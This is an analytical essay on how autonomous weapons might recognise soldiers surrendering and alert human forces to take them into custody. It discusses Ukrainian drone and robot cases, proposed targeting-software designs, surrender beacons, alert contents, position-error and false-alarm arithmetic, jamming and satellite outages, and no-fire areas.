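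The robots belong to NC13, a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Heavy drones carry them 15 to 20 kilometres into the Russian rear, and they drive further in from there. Lisunova dates the first successful operation to January 2026 and counts more than 100 operations of all kinds since then, including attacks on dugouts and supply lines. She writes that the robots "sometimes" take prisoners, but does not give a date, place or number of captives for any case. She also does not describe human soldiers taking over from the robots, although prisoners sent to Ukrainian positions would presumably have met soldiers there.

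The distances also raise doubts. A prisoner 15 kilometres behind Russian lines would need about three hours to walk out at an ordinary pace, even on a straight route, with Russian troops around him most of the way. Any of them who saw him walking beside a Ukrainian robot would have reason to fire at both. Captures at that distance may have happened, but captures close to the front would be much easier, and a dated case with a named unit would be far better evidence than a general description.

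Lisunova also mentions an intercepted conversation in which Russian soldiers argued that Ukrainian robots could not have got so far into the rear, and suspected that their own side was firing on them. Soldiers this confused may not know whom they would be surrendering to, so a robot meant to accept surrenders would have to make clear which side it belonged to.

Robots are also easy to lose. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots in that attack, in November 2026. Axe expects the setback to matter little, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. But if a robot guarding a prisoner were destroyed during such an attack, no Ukrainian soldier would be close enough to take over, and Russian drones would be overhead.

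### Operation Vivaldi

The largest group of prisoners linked to robots in press reports surrendered during Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the northern Donetsk region in the autumn of 2026. The operation had three announced phases by the end of September, and *Ukraine's Biggest Military Success of 2026* (Revishvili, 2026) described it as essentially complete by 21 October. Ukraine reported capturing more than 250 Russians in the third phase.

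*Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026), a CNN report, opens with the official Ukrainian account that robots that were dropped behind Russian lines, and armoured carriers packed with explosives, led to the captures. It quotes the corps commander, Andriy Biletskyi, on one assault in which Ukrainian forces airdropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian lines. The robots were not autonomous, because people in command centres deep inside Ukrainian territory controlled them remotely and used them to attack from an unexpected direction.

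The surrender itself looked quite traditional. A video from the Third Army Corps shows dozens of Russians walking through a forest in single file with their heads down, while Ukrainian soldiers guard them closely. The guards herd them into a tight formation and make them hold a roll call. Some of the prisoners say they had eaten bark and grass and drunk from puddles. CNN could not verify the video or the Ukrainian claims, but it noted that prominent Russian military bloggers were demanding answers about the command failures and supply shortages behind the surrenders.

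In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), the corps's chief of staff, Petro Horbatenko, explained why the men surrendered. He said Ukrainian forces had completely surrounded them and they had run out of food and water. Their commanders kept assuring them that they were safely in the rear and that the vehicles they heard were Russian. Whole units then surrendered with their officers, and the Ukrainians brought them out in an organised way. Horbatenko did not mention robots in his explanation.

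Robots contributed to the fighting that led up to the surrender. In a statement in Revishvili's *Operation Vivaldi, First-hand Insights* (2026), Biletskyi describes old Soviet armoured carriers that the corps had converted into explosive robots and used to break into Russian strongholds. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* (2026) describes the airdropped robots attacking Russian troops. It presents the drops as the first in history, which is hard to reconcile with Lisunova's date of January unless the earlier operations were still secret. NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said robots carried out 80 per cent of supply runs and 90 per cent of casualty evacuations during parts of the operation.

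So the robots probably helped to cut the Russians off, and hunger and encirclement then made them surrender. None of these accounts describes any of the 250 surrendering to a robot, and the only published pictures of their captivity show human guards. Lisunova's general claim that robots can take prisoners may still be true of other, smaller incidents in the same offensive.

The Russian officers seem to have organised the surrender and brought their men out as units. This matters for the handoff because it was as clear who had surrendered as it was with the crew of U-570. But 250 people need many guards, and Ukraine could supply them because its infantry was advancing through the area. If only robots had reached those positions, the Russians would have had nobody to surrender to, even with officers leading them.

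The evacuation figure is encouraging, though. A robot that can evacuate a wounded Ukrainian under fire could in principle also collect a wounded Russian who is unable to follow a drone on foot. His captors would have to decide that he was worth the risk to the vehicle, and someone would still have to load him onto it.

### What the armies choose to publish

Nearly every drone case above comes from a military that wanted to publicize it. Ukrainian units released the videos, and Russian officers told their stories to a state agency. Both sides have the same reasons to publicize these cases. Footage of a prisoner drinking water may persuade other soldiers to surrender, while footage of someone dying with his hands raised would discourage them.

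Soldiers are certainly killed after surrendering in this war. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Executed at Least 345 Surrendered Soldiers*, from an outlet with links to the Ukrainian government, reports that Russian forces have killed at least 345 Ukrainians after they surrendered. The figure covers killings of every kind, so it does not measure how drone operators behave. But it is far larger than the number of Russian surrender stories in circulation, and someone who read only RIA's two reports would not suspect it. Ukrainian outlets have less reason to look for killings by their own side.

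Some soldiers also die on the way to custody. Horbatenko told NV that Russian forces try to kill their own soldiers when they see them surrendering, and that Ukraine would otherwise have taken even more prisoners during Vivaldi. This is a Ukrainian officer's accusation against the enemy, but it points to a kind of failure that leaves no prisoner to interview and that a Ukrainian operator could not have prevented by recognising the surrender.

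Ukraine has strong practical reasons to capture Russian soldiers alive. It exchanges them for its own people in Russian captivity and, 24 Канал reports, pays its soldiers cash bonuses for taking prisoners. An operator who notices raised hands therefore has good reason to stop the attack and call someone to collect the prisoner. An army might be much less willing to send anyone out to collect prisoners if it used autonomous weapons because it was short of soldiers and its enemy did not exchange prisoners.

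The published cases are good evidence that soldiers can understand a drone's movements and that some will follow one across a battlefield into captivity. They cannot establish how often operators spare a person they see surrendering. Estimating that would also require reviewing the unpublished footage, including recordings that end in a strike, and the two armies hold almost all of it.

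## From detection to alert

The Ukrainian drone operator near Bakhmut could improvise when a soldier signalled surrender. An autonomous weapon has nobody at the controls, so its designers have to write each step of the response into the software beforehand, including what the weapon should do if a step fails.

### The weapon's states

Engineers often describe such software as a set of states. The weapon is in one state at a time, and a defined event moves it to another. The weapon's part in a handoff needs about seven states.

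| State | What moves the weapon on | What could return it to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Its sensors pick up a sign of surrender, such as raised hands | It is already free to attack |
| Possible surrender | It cancels the attack on that person | A better view shows that the first reading was wrong |
| Attack paused | It has a position for the person and can keep him in view | He commits a hostile act, such as opening fire |
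| Tracking | It has gathered enough evidence to justify an alert | A hostile act, or an attempt to escape |
| Alert sent | A human confirms receipt | The same, but never silence alone |
| Alert acknowledged | The custody team reports that it has the person | The same, or a human finding that he never surrendered |
| Handed over | It resumes its mission elsewhere | Nothing, as far as this person is concerned |

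The weapon should pause its attack almost immediately at the first sign of surrender, because it might kill the man if it waited for strong evidence. It makes sense to require more evidence before alerting forces, since a mistaken alert can send soldiers across open ground for nothing, while a mistaken pause is usually easy to reverse. The weapon can collect that evidence while it tracks him.

Some weapons can't pause. Sparrow discusses torpedoes, some of which can run for half an hour or more before impact. If the target ship surrendered in that time, he argues, its destruction would be a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that it was a lawful target at launch and had shown no sign of giving up. A handoff is possible only if the weapon can still break off its attack when it detects the signal.

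It is hard to write a good rule for what the weapon should do when it loses sight of the person. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 80 metres a minute, so after ten minutes he could be anywhere within 800 metres of where the weapon last detected him, a circle of about two square kilometres. If the weapon goes back to searching, it may find the same man with his arms down and attack him. Sparing everyone in the circle would prevent this, but it would also spare enemy soldiers who are still fighting. As a compromise, the weapon could hold fire inside the circle for a fixed time and alert human forces that it has lost him, but any time limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

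Sparrow accepts that a weapon could plausibly recognise a trick if soldiers signalled surrender and then opened fire as soon as it stopped attacking. But if the same soldiers raised their hands again, he argues, one could resume the attack only if one were extremely confident that the first surrender was a deliberate deception and that they intended another. They might have panicked the first time, or one man might have fired while the others meant to give up.

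Attempts to escape are even harder to judge from the air, as the case of the dump truck near Baghdad showed. It would be safer to let the weapon respond by itself only to something as plain as gunfire, and to let a human decide whether someone is trying to escape. If the weapon couldn't contact a human, it would keep tracking that person.

### Published designs

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014) proposes one of the few explicit rules for how an autonomous weapon should respond to surrender. Each time the weapon senses a target, it builds a "codified key", a time-stamped bundle of data about that target. The key triggers one of fourteen switching rules. Under Rule 8, "target-surrendered", the weapon tracks the target continuously and does not attack.

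As worded, Musandu's Rule 8 applies to a target that has complied with a demand to surrender. A soldier who surrenders before the weapon demands it would seem to fall outside the rule, although most people who have surrendered to aircraft did so unprompted. Musandu does include a useful safeguard. If a key triggers two rules at once, such as one to attack and one to spare, the weapon cancels any attack it has not yet carried out and waits for a new key.

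That protection may not last, because the weapon keeps generating keys. The next key could trigger Rule 4, which allows an attack on the source of any hostile action, or the "Gotcha" rule, which allows an attack on a target whose behaviour the weapon has learned to classify as hostile. Musandu does not give the surrender rule priority over either, so a man who lowered his tired arms could lose his protection at the next sensor reading.

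Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, approached the problem through the red cross emblem, which a sensor may fail to detect from a distance. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, they proposed that an autonomous weapon should recognise wounded and surrendering people by itself "and if possible, inform the operator". In the journal version, *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024), a fully autonomous drone would abort the attack automatically, while a partly automated one would inform its operator, who might then abort.

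The words "if possible" matter a great deal for a handoff. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that drones usually have limited communications, so the force operating the drone may never learn that it spared anyone. Aborting without an alert achieves their main aim of preventing the strike, but it leaves the surrendering soldier standing in the open with nobody coming to take him into custody.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) proposes software with a narrower role. It could only veto attacks on protected people or objects, never choose targets. Two companies tested image-recognition software for the project, and it identified a person with a white flag, another with his hands behind his head, and two people with raised hands and an AK-47 lying apart from them. The published examples don't include error rates.

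Devitt and colleagues suggest looking for surrender as a sequence in which a person holds a gun, discards it and puts his hands up. This is better evidence than a single image because it shows what happened to the weapon. But it works only if the camera is on him before he discards the gun, since a drone that arrives later captures only the end of the sequence.

They also explain that if the human operator and the machine disagree, either can stop an attack, so the weapon strikes a protected person only if both miss the signs. If each misses one surrender in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss one in a hundred. An autonomous weapon has no operator to check it, so with the same miss rate it would attack one surrendering person in ten.

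The designs that go furthest with tracking and reporting are for maritime missions unrelated to surrender. In *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, Brutzman and McGhee (2019) of the US Naval Postgraduate School drew up missions for uncrewed craft. In one, a craft searches for a lifeboat, reports its position and marks it with a beacon, then stays close and sends periodic reports until another craft or ship relieves it. If it runs low on fuel, it makes a best effort to help before it stops, perhaps by landing on the lifeboat, attaching itself or drifting nearby with a beacon running until its power runs out.

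Much of this would carry over to a surrendering person on land, though he might not want an armed drone to land beside him. Each step in the diagrams can end in success, failure or an unexpected exception. If the designer has not defined what counts as failure, the craft carries on by default as though the step had succeeded. This default would be dangerous in a weapon, which could move from "alert sent" to the next state when the alert had never left the aircraft. Every step in a handoff would therefore need its own rule for failure.

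The same set of diagrams includes a mission in which uncrewed craft defend a merchant ship from pirates. The craft warn the pirates and, with human authorisation, attack them. The diagrams have branches for pirates who retreat and pirates who attack, but none for pirates who surrender. So although the set covers both using force and watching over helpless people, it has no path from attacking people to watching over them.

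Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report prepared for the arms manufacturer Raytheon, explain that the commander in these missions has to choose a craft's default behaviour in advance because a distant craft may lose contact. They also want every loop in the software to have a condition that ends it, such as a deadline or low power. It is reasonable to give up a lifeboat search at a deadline, but in a handoff someone has to specify what the weapon does after giving up, because it would ordinarily attack.

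Brutzman (2020) offered a simple test for such orders in the conference presentation *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*. An officer should be able to read the mission and say that a human team could carry it out. The weapon's part in a handoff passes this test up to the alert, since a patrol could also hold its fire, watch and report. After the alert, the two differ because a patrol could also take the man prisoner, which the weapon cannot do.

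None of these publications documents a fielded weapon that runs the whole sequence from search to handover. Musandu's protocol comes without computer code, and Hinck and colleagues describe a proposal. Brutzman and colleagues worked in simulation, and a separate project summary by Brutzman, in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, lists field experiments as future work. An army may have built such a weapon without disclosing it, since armies say little about their targeting software, but anyone who claims that one is in service should have to provide evidence.

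### Surrender beacons

A radio signal from a surrendering soldier could make the surrender easier for the weapon to recognise. Sparrow considered a device that would transmit an internationally agreed "surrender signal" on an agreed frequency. He thought this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, where it would also help crews surrender to human forces. He found it harder to imagine every infantry unit in the world carrying such a device, let alone every soldier, and thought it wildly implausible that militias and insurgents would.

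His stronger objection concerns people without a beacon. If raised hands still count as surrender, the weapon must still be able to recognise them. The beacon removes that need only if states agree that soldiers remain lawful targets until they switch one on. Anyone who had lost his beacon, or whose battery had died, would then have no way to surrender to an autonomous weapon.

Relying on beacons alone is hard to reconcile with Article 41, which does not specify how a person must express the intention to surrender, so beacons make more sense as an additional signal. Sparrow thought the matter open to argument. One could argue that designers have done enough if their weapons respond to a beacon that every unit must carry, because no rule can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds, and human soldiers miss signals too.

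Devitt and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that soldiers could surrender by beacon or text message through Whiteflag, an open standard for messages between the parties to a conflict. They think such a system might have saved Iraqi lives in the 1991 Gulf War. Whiteflag's messages include a digital white flag, a personal distress signal and a request for a ceasefire. It records each message on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, so an army could not easily deny afterwards that someone had tried to surrender.

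A beacon could also send the holder's coordinates, which would help the people coming to collect him. But his own army could listen on an internationally agreed frequency as easily as the enemy could. Horbatenko's accusation that Russian forces kill their own men when they see them surrendering suggests how dangerous that might be. Whiteflag allows encrypted messages that only chosen parties can read, but the soldier would need to have arranged the keys beforehand, which few soldiers surrendering on impulse would have done.

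Hinck and colleagues instead suggest fitting every portable weapon with a radio tag, so that an autonomous weapon would attack only people carrying a tagged weapon. A soldier could then surrender by putting down his rifle and walking away, much as soldiers do already. The scheme would require every manufacturer to fit the tags and every state to add them to its existing weapons. Armies seem unlikely to agree, because the tags would reveal their soldiers' positions to the enemy. Soldiers could also remove the tags and keep fighting while protected from autonomous weapons.

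### What the alert should contain

Without a beacon, the people receiving the alert depend on what the weapon can observe. A useful alert would contain at least the following.

| Item | Use to the people who receive it |
|---|---|
| Position, with its likely error | Finding the person and marking out where others must not fire |
| Time of the observation | Judging how far he may have moved |
| Number of people | Sending enough guards |
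| Visible weapons | Knowing whether a rifle is still within his reach |
| Visible wounds | Deciding whether he can walk or needs a stretcher |
| Image or short video | Checking the weapon's reading and recognising the place |
| Confidence | Choosing which alerts to examine first |
| How long the weapon can stay | Setting the deadline for a replacement or a custody team |

People relaying a report of "no visible weapons" must not change it to "unarmed", since a camera cannot see a grenade in a pocket. If three men raise their hands while a fourth keeps firing from the same trench, the alert must distinguish him from them, and the weapon must keep a separate status for each man. Musandu points out that when one robot takes over from another and there are several moving targets, a third robot will usually have to help, or they may lose a target.

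A video of the seconds before the pause would often be more useful than a still picture, because it could show the man throwing down his rifle. It would also preserve evidence. Sparrow worried that soldiers could fake a surrender and go unpunished if the weapon did not record or transmit what they had done, especially if they then destroyed the weapon. The video would also protect people who really had surrendered, because commanders could not later say that nobody had seen any sign of surrender.

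Musandu's codified key comes closest to this list among the published designs. It includes a time stamp, the sensor readings, whether the target is a combatant, the weapon's remaining fuel and endurance, and the friendly systems nearby. This last item would be a good addition to the alert, since headquarters could use it to identify which other weapons it has to stop. But the key has no separate field for position error or confidence. It also has a field for the target's assumed value, which a surrender alert could leave out because the protection doesn't depend on rank.

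### How far off the position could be

A drone usually works out where a person is by combining its own position with the direction in which its camera is pointing. A small mistake in that direction becomes a larger one on the ground. On flat ground, the error along the line of sight is approximately:

ground error ≈ slant range × angular error ÷ sine of the depression angle

The slant range is the straight-line distance from the drone to the person. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the camera is pointing, and the angular error has to be in radians. If a drone is 1,000 metres away with its camera pointing 30° down, an angular error of 1°, or about 0.0175 radians, shifts the camera's line of sight by 1,000 × 0.0175 = 17.5 metres at that distance. The error on the ground is larger because the line of sight meets the ground at a slant. Dividing 17.5 metres by the sine of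 30°, which is 0.5, gives a ground error of about 35 metres.

A position that is off by 35 metres could put the person in the wrong trench or on the wrong side of a street. At a shallower angle, with the camera pointing only 10° down, the same 1° error moves the position by about 100 metres.

Once it has paused its attack, the weapon can reduce the position error by moving closer. At a distance of 300 metres and an angle of 60°, the error falls to about 6 metres. This also gives a better image, though the man below may think the drone is about to attack. A laser rangefinder, which Hinck and colleagues list among the equipment drones can carry, can also reduce the error. It measures the distance directly, so the 1° error in the original example shifts the position by only about 9 metres.

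None of these figures includes error in the drone's own position, which could be far larger than 35 metres if the enemy were jamming or falsifying satellite-navigation signals. Hilly ground adds further error. An image is a valuable backup because a soldier who recognises a burnt-out tank or a bend in the road can find the place even if the coordinates are wrong.

The position also goes out of date. After five minutes, a man walking at an ordinary pace could be 400 metres away, so the original 35 metres would hardly matter. Periodic reports, like those in the lifeboat mission, would deal with this better than a more accurate first alert.

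### How many alerts would be real

Suppose an autonomous weapon encounters 1,000 people, 10 of whom are surrendering. Its software detects 90% of real surrenders and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other people. These numbers are invented, but they describe software that many people would call good.

The weapon sends alerts for nine of the ten people who are surrendering. It also sends them for 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 people. Headquarters therefore receives about 59 alerts, of which nine (roughly 15%) are real. Most of the alerts are false because so few of the people were surrendering. The tenth surrendering person produces no alert, and the weapon may attack him.

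The confidence figure in an alert can mislead. An officer who has heard that the software is "90% accurate" may take each alert as 90% likely to be real. It would be more useful to tell him how many of the earlier alerts in similar conditions were real.

The share of alerts that are real depends on how many people are surrendering. If 100 of the 1,000 people were surrendering, as might happen when a hungry and surrounded force collapses, the same software would send 90 true alerts and 45 false ones, so two-thirds would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% in the original example would make nearly half of the alerts real. But the 5% figure assumes that nobody is trying to fool the software. Once enemy soldiers learned that raising their hands stopped an attack, more of them would do it without meaning to surrender.

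At 15%, a commander who sent a team to every alert would send six or seven teams for each person who was really surrendering. A false alarm usually leads the team to an enemy soldier who has not surrendered and may still have his rifle. Suppose one soldier is killed on 2% of trips. The force would then lose about one soldier for every eight prisoners, compared with one for every fifty if all the alerts were real. Few commanders would accept the higher rate for long, and after several bad trips they would probably stop sending anyone, even to the nine people who were really surrendering.

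Having a person check the alerts before any soldiers leave would help a great deal. Suppose an officer looks at the images from all 59 alerts, keeps eight of the nine real ones and rejects 45 of the 50 false ones. Eight of the remaining 13 alerts would then be real. The check would take perhaps an hour or two in total. It would help less if the officer and the software made the same mistakes, as they might with a blurred picture taken through smoke. In doubtful cases, headquarters could send a remotely operated drone for a closer look before risking any soldiers.

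The officer in this example still rejects one person who is really surrendering. That person stays alive if the rejection only stops a team from setting out, but the mistake kills him if it also releases the weapon to attack. The software should therefore treat withholding a team and permitting an attack as separate decisions, and require much stronger evidence to permit an attack.

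## Getting the alert through and stopping other weapons

The figures in that example hold only if every alert reaches headquarters, and many would not. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam a radio link by drowning it out with noise. Jamming can cut a remotely operated drone off from its operator, but a weapon that needs no operator can keep working. Sparrow considers the ability to work without reliable communications one of the main advantages of autonomy. He raised it as an objection to proposals to require human approval before each attack, since the weapons would then be useless where armies most wanted them.

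The same problem affects a weapon that has to summon soldiers. Autonomy is most useful to an army where jamming is heavy, which is also where an alert about a surrendering person is least likely to get through. Experience in Ukraine supports Sparrow's premise. The Council on Foreign Relations describes AI and autonomy as vital for guiding Ukrainian drones when jamming cuts their links to their operators.

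The conflict is less severe for alerts than for permission to attack. A request for permission usually needs an answer within seconds, while an alert that arrives ten minutes late may still save someone. The essential parts of an alert (a position, a time and a few facts about the person) also fit into a few hundred characters, which a link far too weak for live video might still carry. The video clip could follow once the link improved.

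### How each kind of link fails

| Link | What usually breaks it | Consequence for an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Jamming, distance, hills and buildings | Weakest when the weapon is low and close to the person |
| Relay network | The enemy finds and destroys or jams a relay | The alert can take another route, if there is one |
| Satellite | Tree cover, jamming or a decision by the provider | It reaches far, but a whole force can lose it at once |
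| Fibre-optic cable | The cable snaps or runs out | Jamming can't stop it, but the weapon is tied to its launch site |

Direct radio tends to fail close to the target. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of military technology in Ukraine, describes drones whose pilots hand control to onboard software for the last few hundred metres of an attack, because jamming or terrain often cuts the link there. An autonomous weapon would often be about that close when it detected raised hands, so it might be unable to radio an alert. After pausing its attack, it could climb, which might restore a clear path to the nearest receiver.

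Relays extend a radio's range. In a mesh network, each radio passes on messages for the others, so an alert can go around a hill or a broken relay. Drones can also serve as relays, but Kostiuk and colleagues warn that the enemy detects them easily. Satellite terminals need no chain of relays, though they can lose their connection under foliage, where soldiers often hide. The Lowy Institute concludes that crews of Ukraine's ground robots still need backup radios and airborne relays in addition to satellite links.

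A fibre-optic cable, which the drone unspools behind it, avoids jamming altogether. Kostiuk and colleagues give a usual range of 10 to 25 kilometres for Russian drones of this type, with some reports of 50 or even 65. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. According to The Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50-kilometre spool has also risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled attack drone can cost as little as $350.

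A drone with a working cable usually has a pilot at the other end, so the army has less reason to make it autonomous. For the handoff, a cable might be more useful on a relay drone, which could hover near the front and collect alerts by radio from several autonomous weapons.

An army's own jamming can also block its alerts. Kostiuk and colleagues note that jammers can interrupt friendly communications and collapse networks, so units have to coordinate their jamming, often down to the platoon. A platoon that jammed every frequency to protect itself from drones might miss an alert that a man 500 metres away wanted to surrender to it.

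### Jamming losses and satellite outages

Most recent figures on jamming come from the units that do it. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) says that this Ukrainian corps electronically suppresses "up to 95%" of enemy drones, but does not explain how the corps counted them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days* relays a report from the 413th "Raid" Regiment, whose total works out to about 37 drones a day. Calculating a loss rate would also require knowing how many drones got past the regiment.

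Neither figure gives the chance that a short alert would get through. The drone figures probably overstate how often alerts would fail, because an alert needs only a brief connection, while a pilot needs a fairly steady link to keep flying. However, an army would send autonomous weapons to the places with the worst jamming.

Jamming can also cause an alert that does arrive to give the wrong location. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. If a drone's navigation suffered as badly, headquarters might receive the alert promptly but protect the wrong area.

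Satellite links resist jamming better, but both armies in Ukraine learned in 2026 how much they depended on one American company, SpaceX. On 1 February it blocked Russian forces from using its Starlink network in Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* reports that Russian infantry then had to control their ground robots from handheld consoles nearby. The Atlantic Council thinks communications failures contributed significantly to Russia's problems at the front, where Ukrainian forces advanced ten to twelve kilometres in two places within weeks.

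Ukraine had its own disruption on 14 October. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) quotes Serhiy Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser, as saying that SpaceX had, without warning Ukraine, stopped the military version of Starlink from working above 160 km/h. One Ukrainian corps observed dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h and said units had cancelled missions. The service was working again the next morning. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reports that SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, said the US military and ultimately the president decided any limits, while the White House anonymously denied any involvement.

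Ukrainian officials complained of the same thing in November. In *Обмеження Starshield зривають 100% місій із перехоплення дронів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Axios report, an official says restrictions affected 10% of missions on the first day, 50% on the second and 100% on the third. Katola (2026), in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, also reports that SpaceX denied anything had changed. Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, wrote that he could not verify the Ukrainian claims.

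A speed limit would interfere less with an alert than with a piloted attack. A quadcopter hovering near a surrendering person is well below 160 km/h, and a weapon could resend its message after a 20-second gap. A fast fixed-wing drone would have more trouble, because it can't hover and may not be able to slow down enough. A complete block like the one in February would stop satellite alerts from every weapon in the force, however slowly it flew.

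### Why repeating the message is not enough

Suppose each attempt to send an alert has a 30% chance of success, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the next no more likely to fail. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 3%. So at least one alert gets through about 97% of the time:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The numbers are invented, but the method is a common way of judging a link, and it can badly mislead. If a jammer covers the whole area, the attempts are not independent, because the same jammer blocks all of them. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that such a jammer is running throughout. The alert can get through only in the other 60% of cases:

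0.6 × 0.97 ≈ 0.58

The success rate falls from 97% to about 58%. Ten more attempts would barely help, since repetition can't raise the rate above 60%. The weapon needs a way around the jammer. If it could reach a working link in half of the cases where its first ten attempts failed, the overall success rate would rise to about 79%.

A second radio adds little if the jammer covers its frequency too. Pairing a radio with a satellite terminal is better because the two usually fail for different reasons, but a weapon in a forest under heavy jamming could lose both.

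### When nobody answers

The weapon needs an acknowledgement because what it should do next depends on whether anyone is coming. If headquarters has received the alert, the weapon should stay with the person for as long as it can, but if nobody has received it, staying may only use up the battery.

If the weapon receives no reply, its alert may still have arrived, because replies can get lost too. Suppose replies also have a 30% chance of getting through, and headquarters replies once to each alert it receives. Each attempt then has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of producing a complete exchange. Even without the area-wide jammer, ten attempts produce at least one complete exchange only 61% of the time, although headquarters receives at least one alert 97% of the time. In 36% of cases, headquarters knows about the surrender but the weapon has received no reply.

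With the 40% chance of area-wide jamming included, the weapon receives no reply in about 63% of cases. In roughly a third of those, headquarters has received the alert. A weapon that flew off after ten unanswered attempts would therefore sometimes leave a surrendering man just as soldiers were setting out to find him.

Headquarters can reduce this risk by repeating its reply until the weapon confirms it, but the confirmation can get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. No fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. Designers therefore have to choose what the weapon does while agreement is still uncertain.

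RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that most ground robots still need a constant link to an operator. Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* warns that "a brief loss of connection does not mean the robot pauses gracefully." An autonomous weapon could be designed to keep moving and attacking without a link, so once it has paused for a surrender, the lack of a reply alone must never cause it to resume.

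The simplest response is to keep trying to send the alert while watching the person. The jamming may stop, so this is sensible for the first few minutes, especially if the weapon can climb or move a short way to get a better signal. But each transmission also gives the enemy a chance to locate the weapon.

After that, the weapon could fly to a place where it has a link. If the nearest such place is six kilometres away and the weapon flies at 60 km/h, the round trip takes 12 minutes, long enough for a man to walk almost a kilometre. When the weapon returns, it might not find him, or might find someone else. Two weapons could avoid this if one carried the message while the other stayed.

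The weapon could also leave a marker, such as coloured smoke, a flashing light or a small radio beacon. The first Hudson crew to see U-570 marked the spot with smoke before the second aircraft found it. But smoke lasts only minutes, and the enemy may be jamming the beacon's frequency. A marker also doesn't show who the person is or whether he is still there, and it can draw fire from his own army. It would work best when the weapon flies off to find a link, because it would give both the returning weapon and the person on the ground a fixed point.

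A reasonable rule would be for the weapon to transmit for a few minutes, then leave a marker and go for help, unless another weapon can carry the message. The alert should include the weapon's planned return time so that soldiers who arrive to find no drone overhead know it left on purpose.

### Declaring a no-fire area

Once the alert arrives, the surrendering person may be safe from the weapon that sent it, but the rest of the force doesn't know about him. A mortar crew may already have his trench on its target list. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte asked in Articles of War how other units would know not to shoot. Their drone had an operator who could at least radio other units. The question is harder to answer for an autonomous weapon, because whoever receives the alert has to contact them instead.

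The usual tool is a no-fire area. Under American doctrine, set out in the manual *Joint Fire Support*, an appropriate commander designates an area of land that units may not fire into or affect with their fire. The ban covers a shell that lands outside the area but throws fragments into it. The headquarters that set up the area can still approve a particular attack inside it, and a commander may respond if enemy troops inside it attack his own. So if one man in a trench keeps shooting, the area doesn't by itself protect the men beside him who have surrendered.

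The weapon has no command authority, so it can only propose a no-fire area. Waiting for a commander to approve it could take too long when shells may be minutes away. A force could decide in advance that every alert creates a temporary no-fire area, for example for ten minutes. An officer would then extend or cancel it.

The size of the area depends heavily on how often the weapon can report. The earlier figures were a 35-metre position error and a walking pace of 80 metres a minute. If the force also wants a 200-metre safety margin around him, the radius must be 35 + 80 + 200 = 315 metres with a report every minute. With a report every ten minutes, it must be 35 + 800 + 200 = 1,035 metres, which makes the area more than ten times as large.

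| Time between reports | Radius needed | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 315 m | 0.3 km² |
| 5 minutes | 635 m | 1.3 km² |
| 10 minutes | 1,035 m | 3.4 km² |

A commander might accept closing a third of a square kilometre to his artillery for half an hour. But three square kilometres may contain dozens of enemy soldiers who are still fighting, and his artillery could no longer attack them. False alarms make this worse. If the 59 alerts in the earlier example all came at once and none of their areas overlapped, they would close about 18 square kilometres at the smallest size, and only nine of those areas would contain someone who was really surrendering. The ten-minute limit and a quick check of the images would make the scheme tolerable.

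If the person surrendering is moving, the protected area has to move with them. Navies already use a "moving haven", a protected zone that travels with a submarine or ship so that friendly forces don't attack it. But a submarine follows a planned course at a planned speed, and a frightened person on foot doesn't. If the weapon has a loudspeaker and the place is reasonably safe, it would be simpler to get the person to stay where they are. If they have to walk, the force could ban fire in a corridor along their route and lift the ban on each stretch after they have passed.

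American no-fire areas are marked with their effective times so that units can tell whether they are still in force. A person who has surrendered is still protected from attack after the area expires, but a gunner who sees it disappear from the map may assume that the surrender has been dealt with. Once an officer has confirmed the surrender, the area should therefore stay in force until the custody team reports that it has the person or an officer cancels the area. If the weapon loses track of the person, an officer has to decide how far to widen the area and for how long.

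### Reaching every weapon that might fire

Headquarters then has to tell everyone who can attack the no-fire area about it. Artillery is probably the easiest to reach, because gunners normally work through a fire-control centre that can check each target against a map. But a shell already in the air will still land, and at long range it may fly for most of a minute. The controller who directs aircraft attacks can tell the crews about the area if their radios work.

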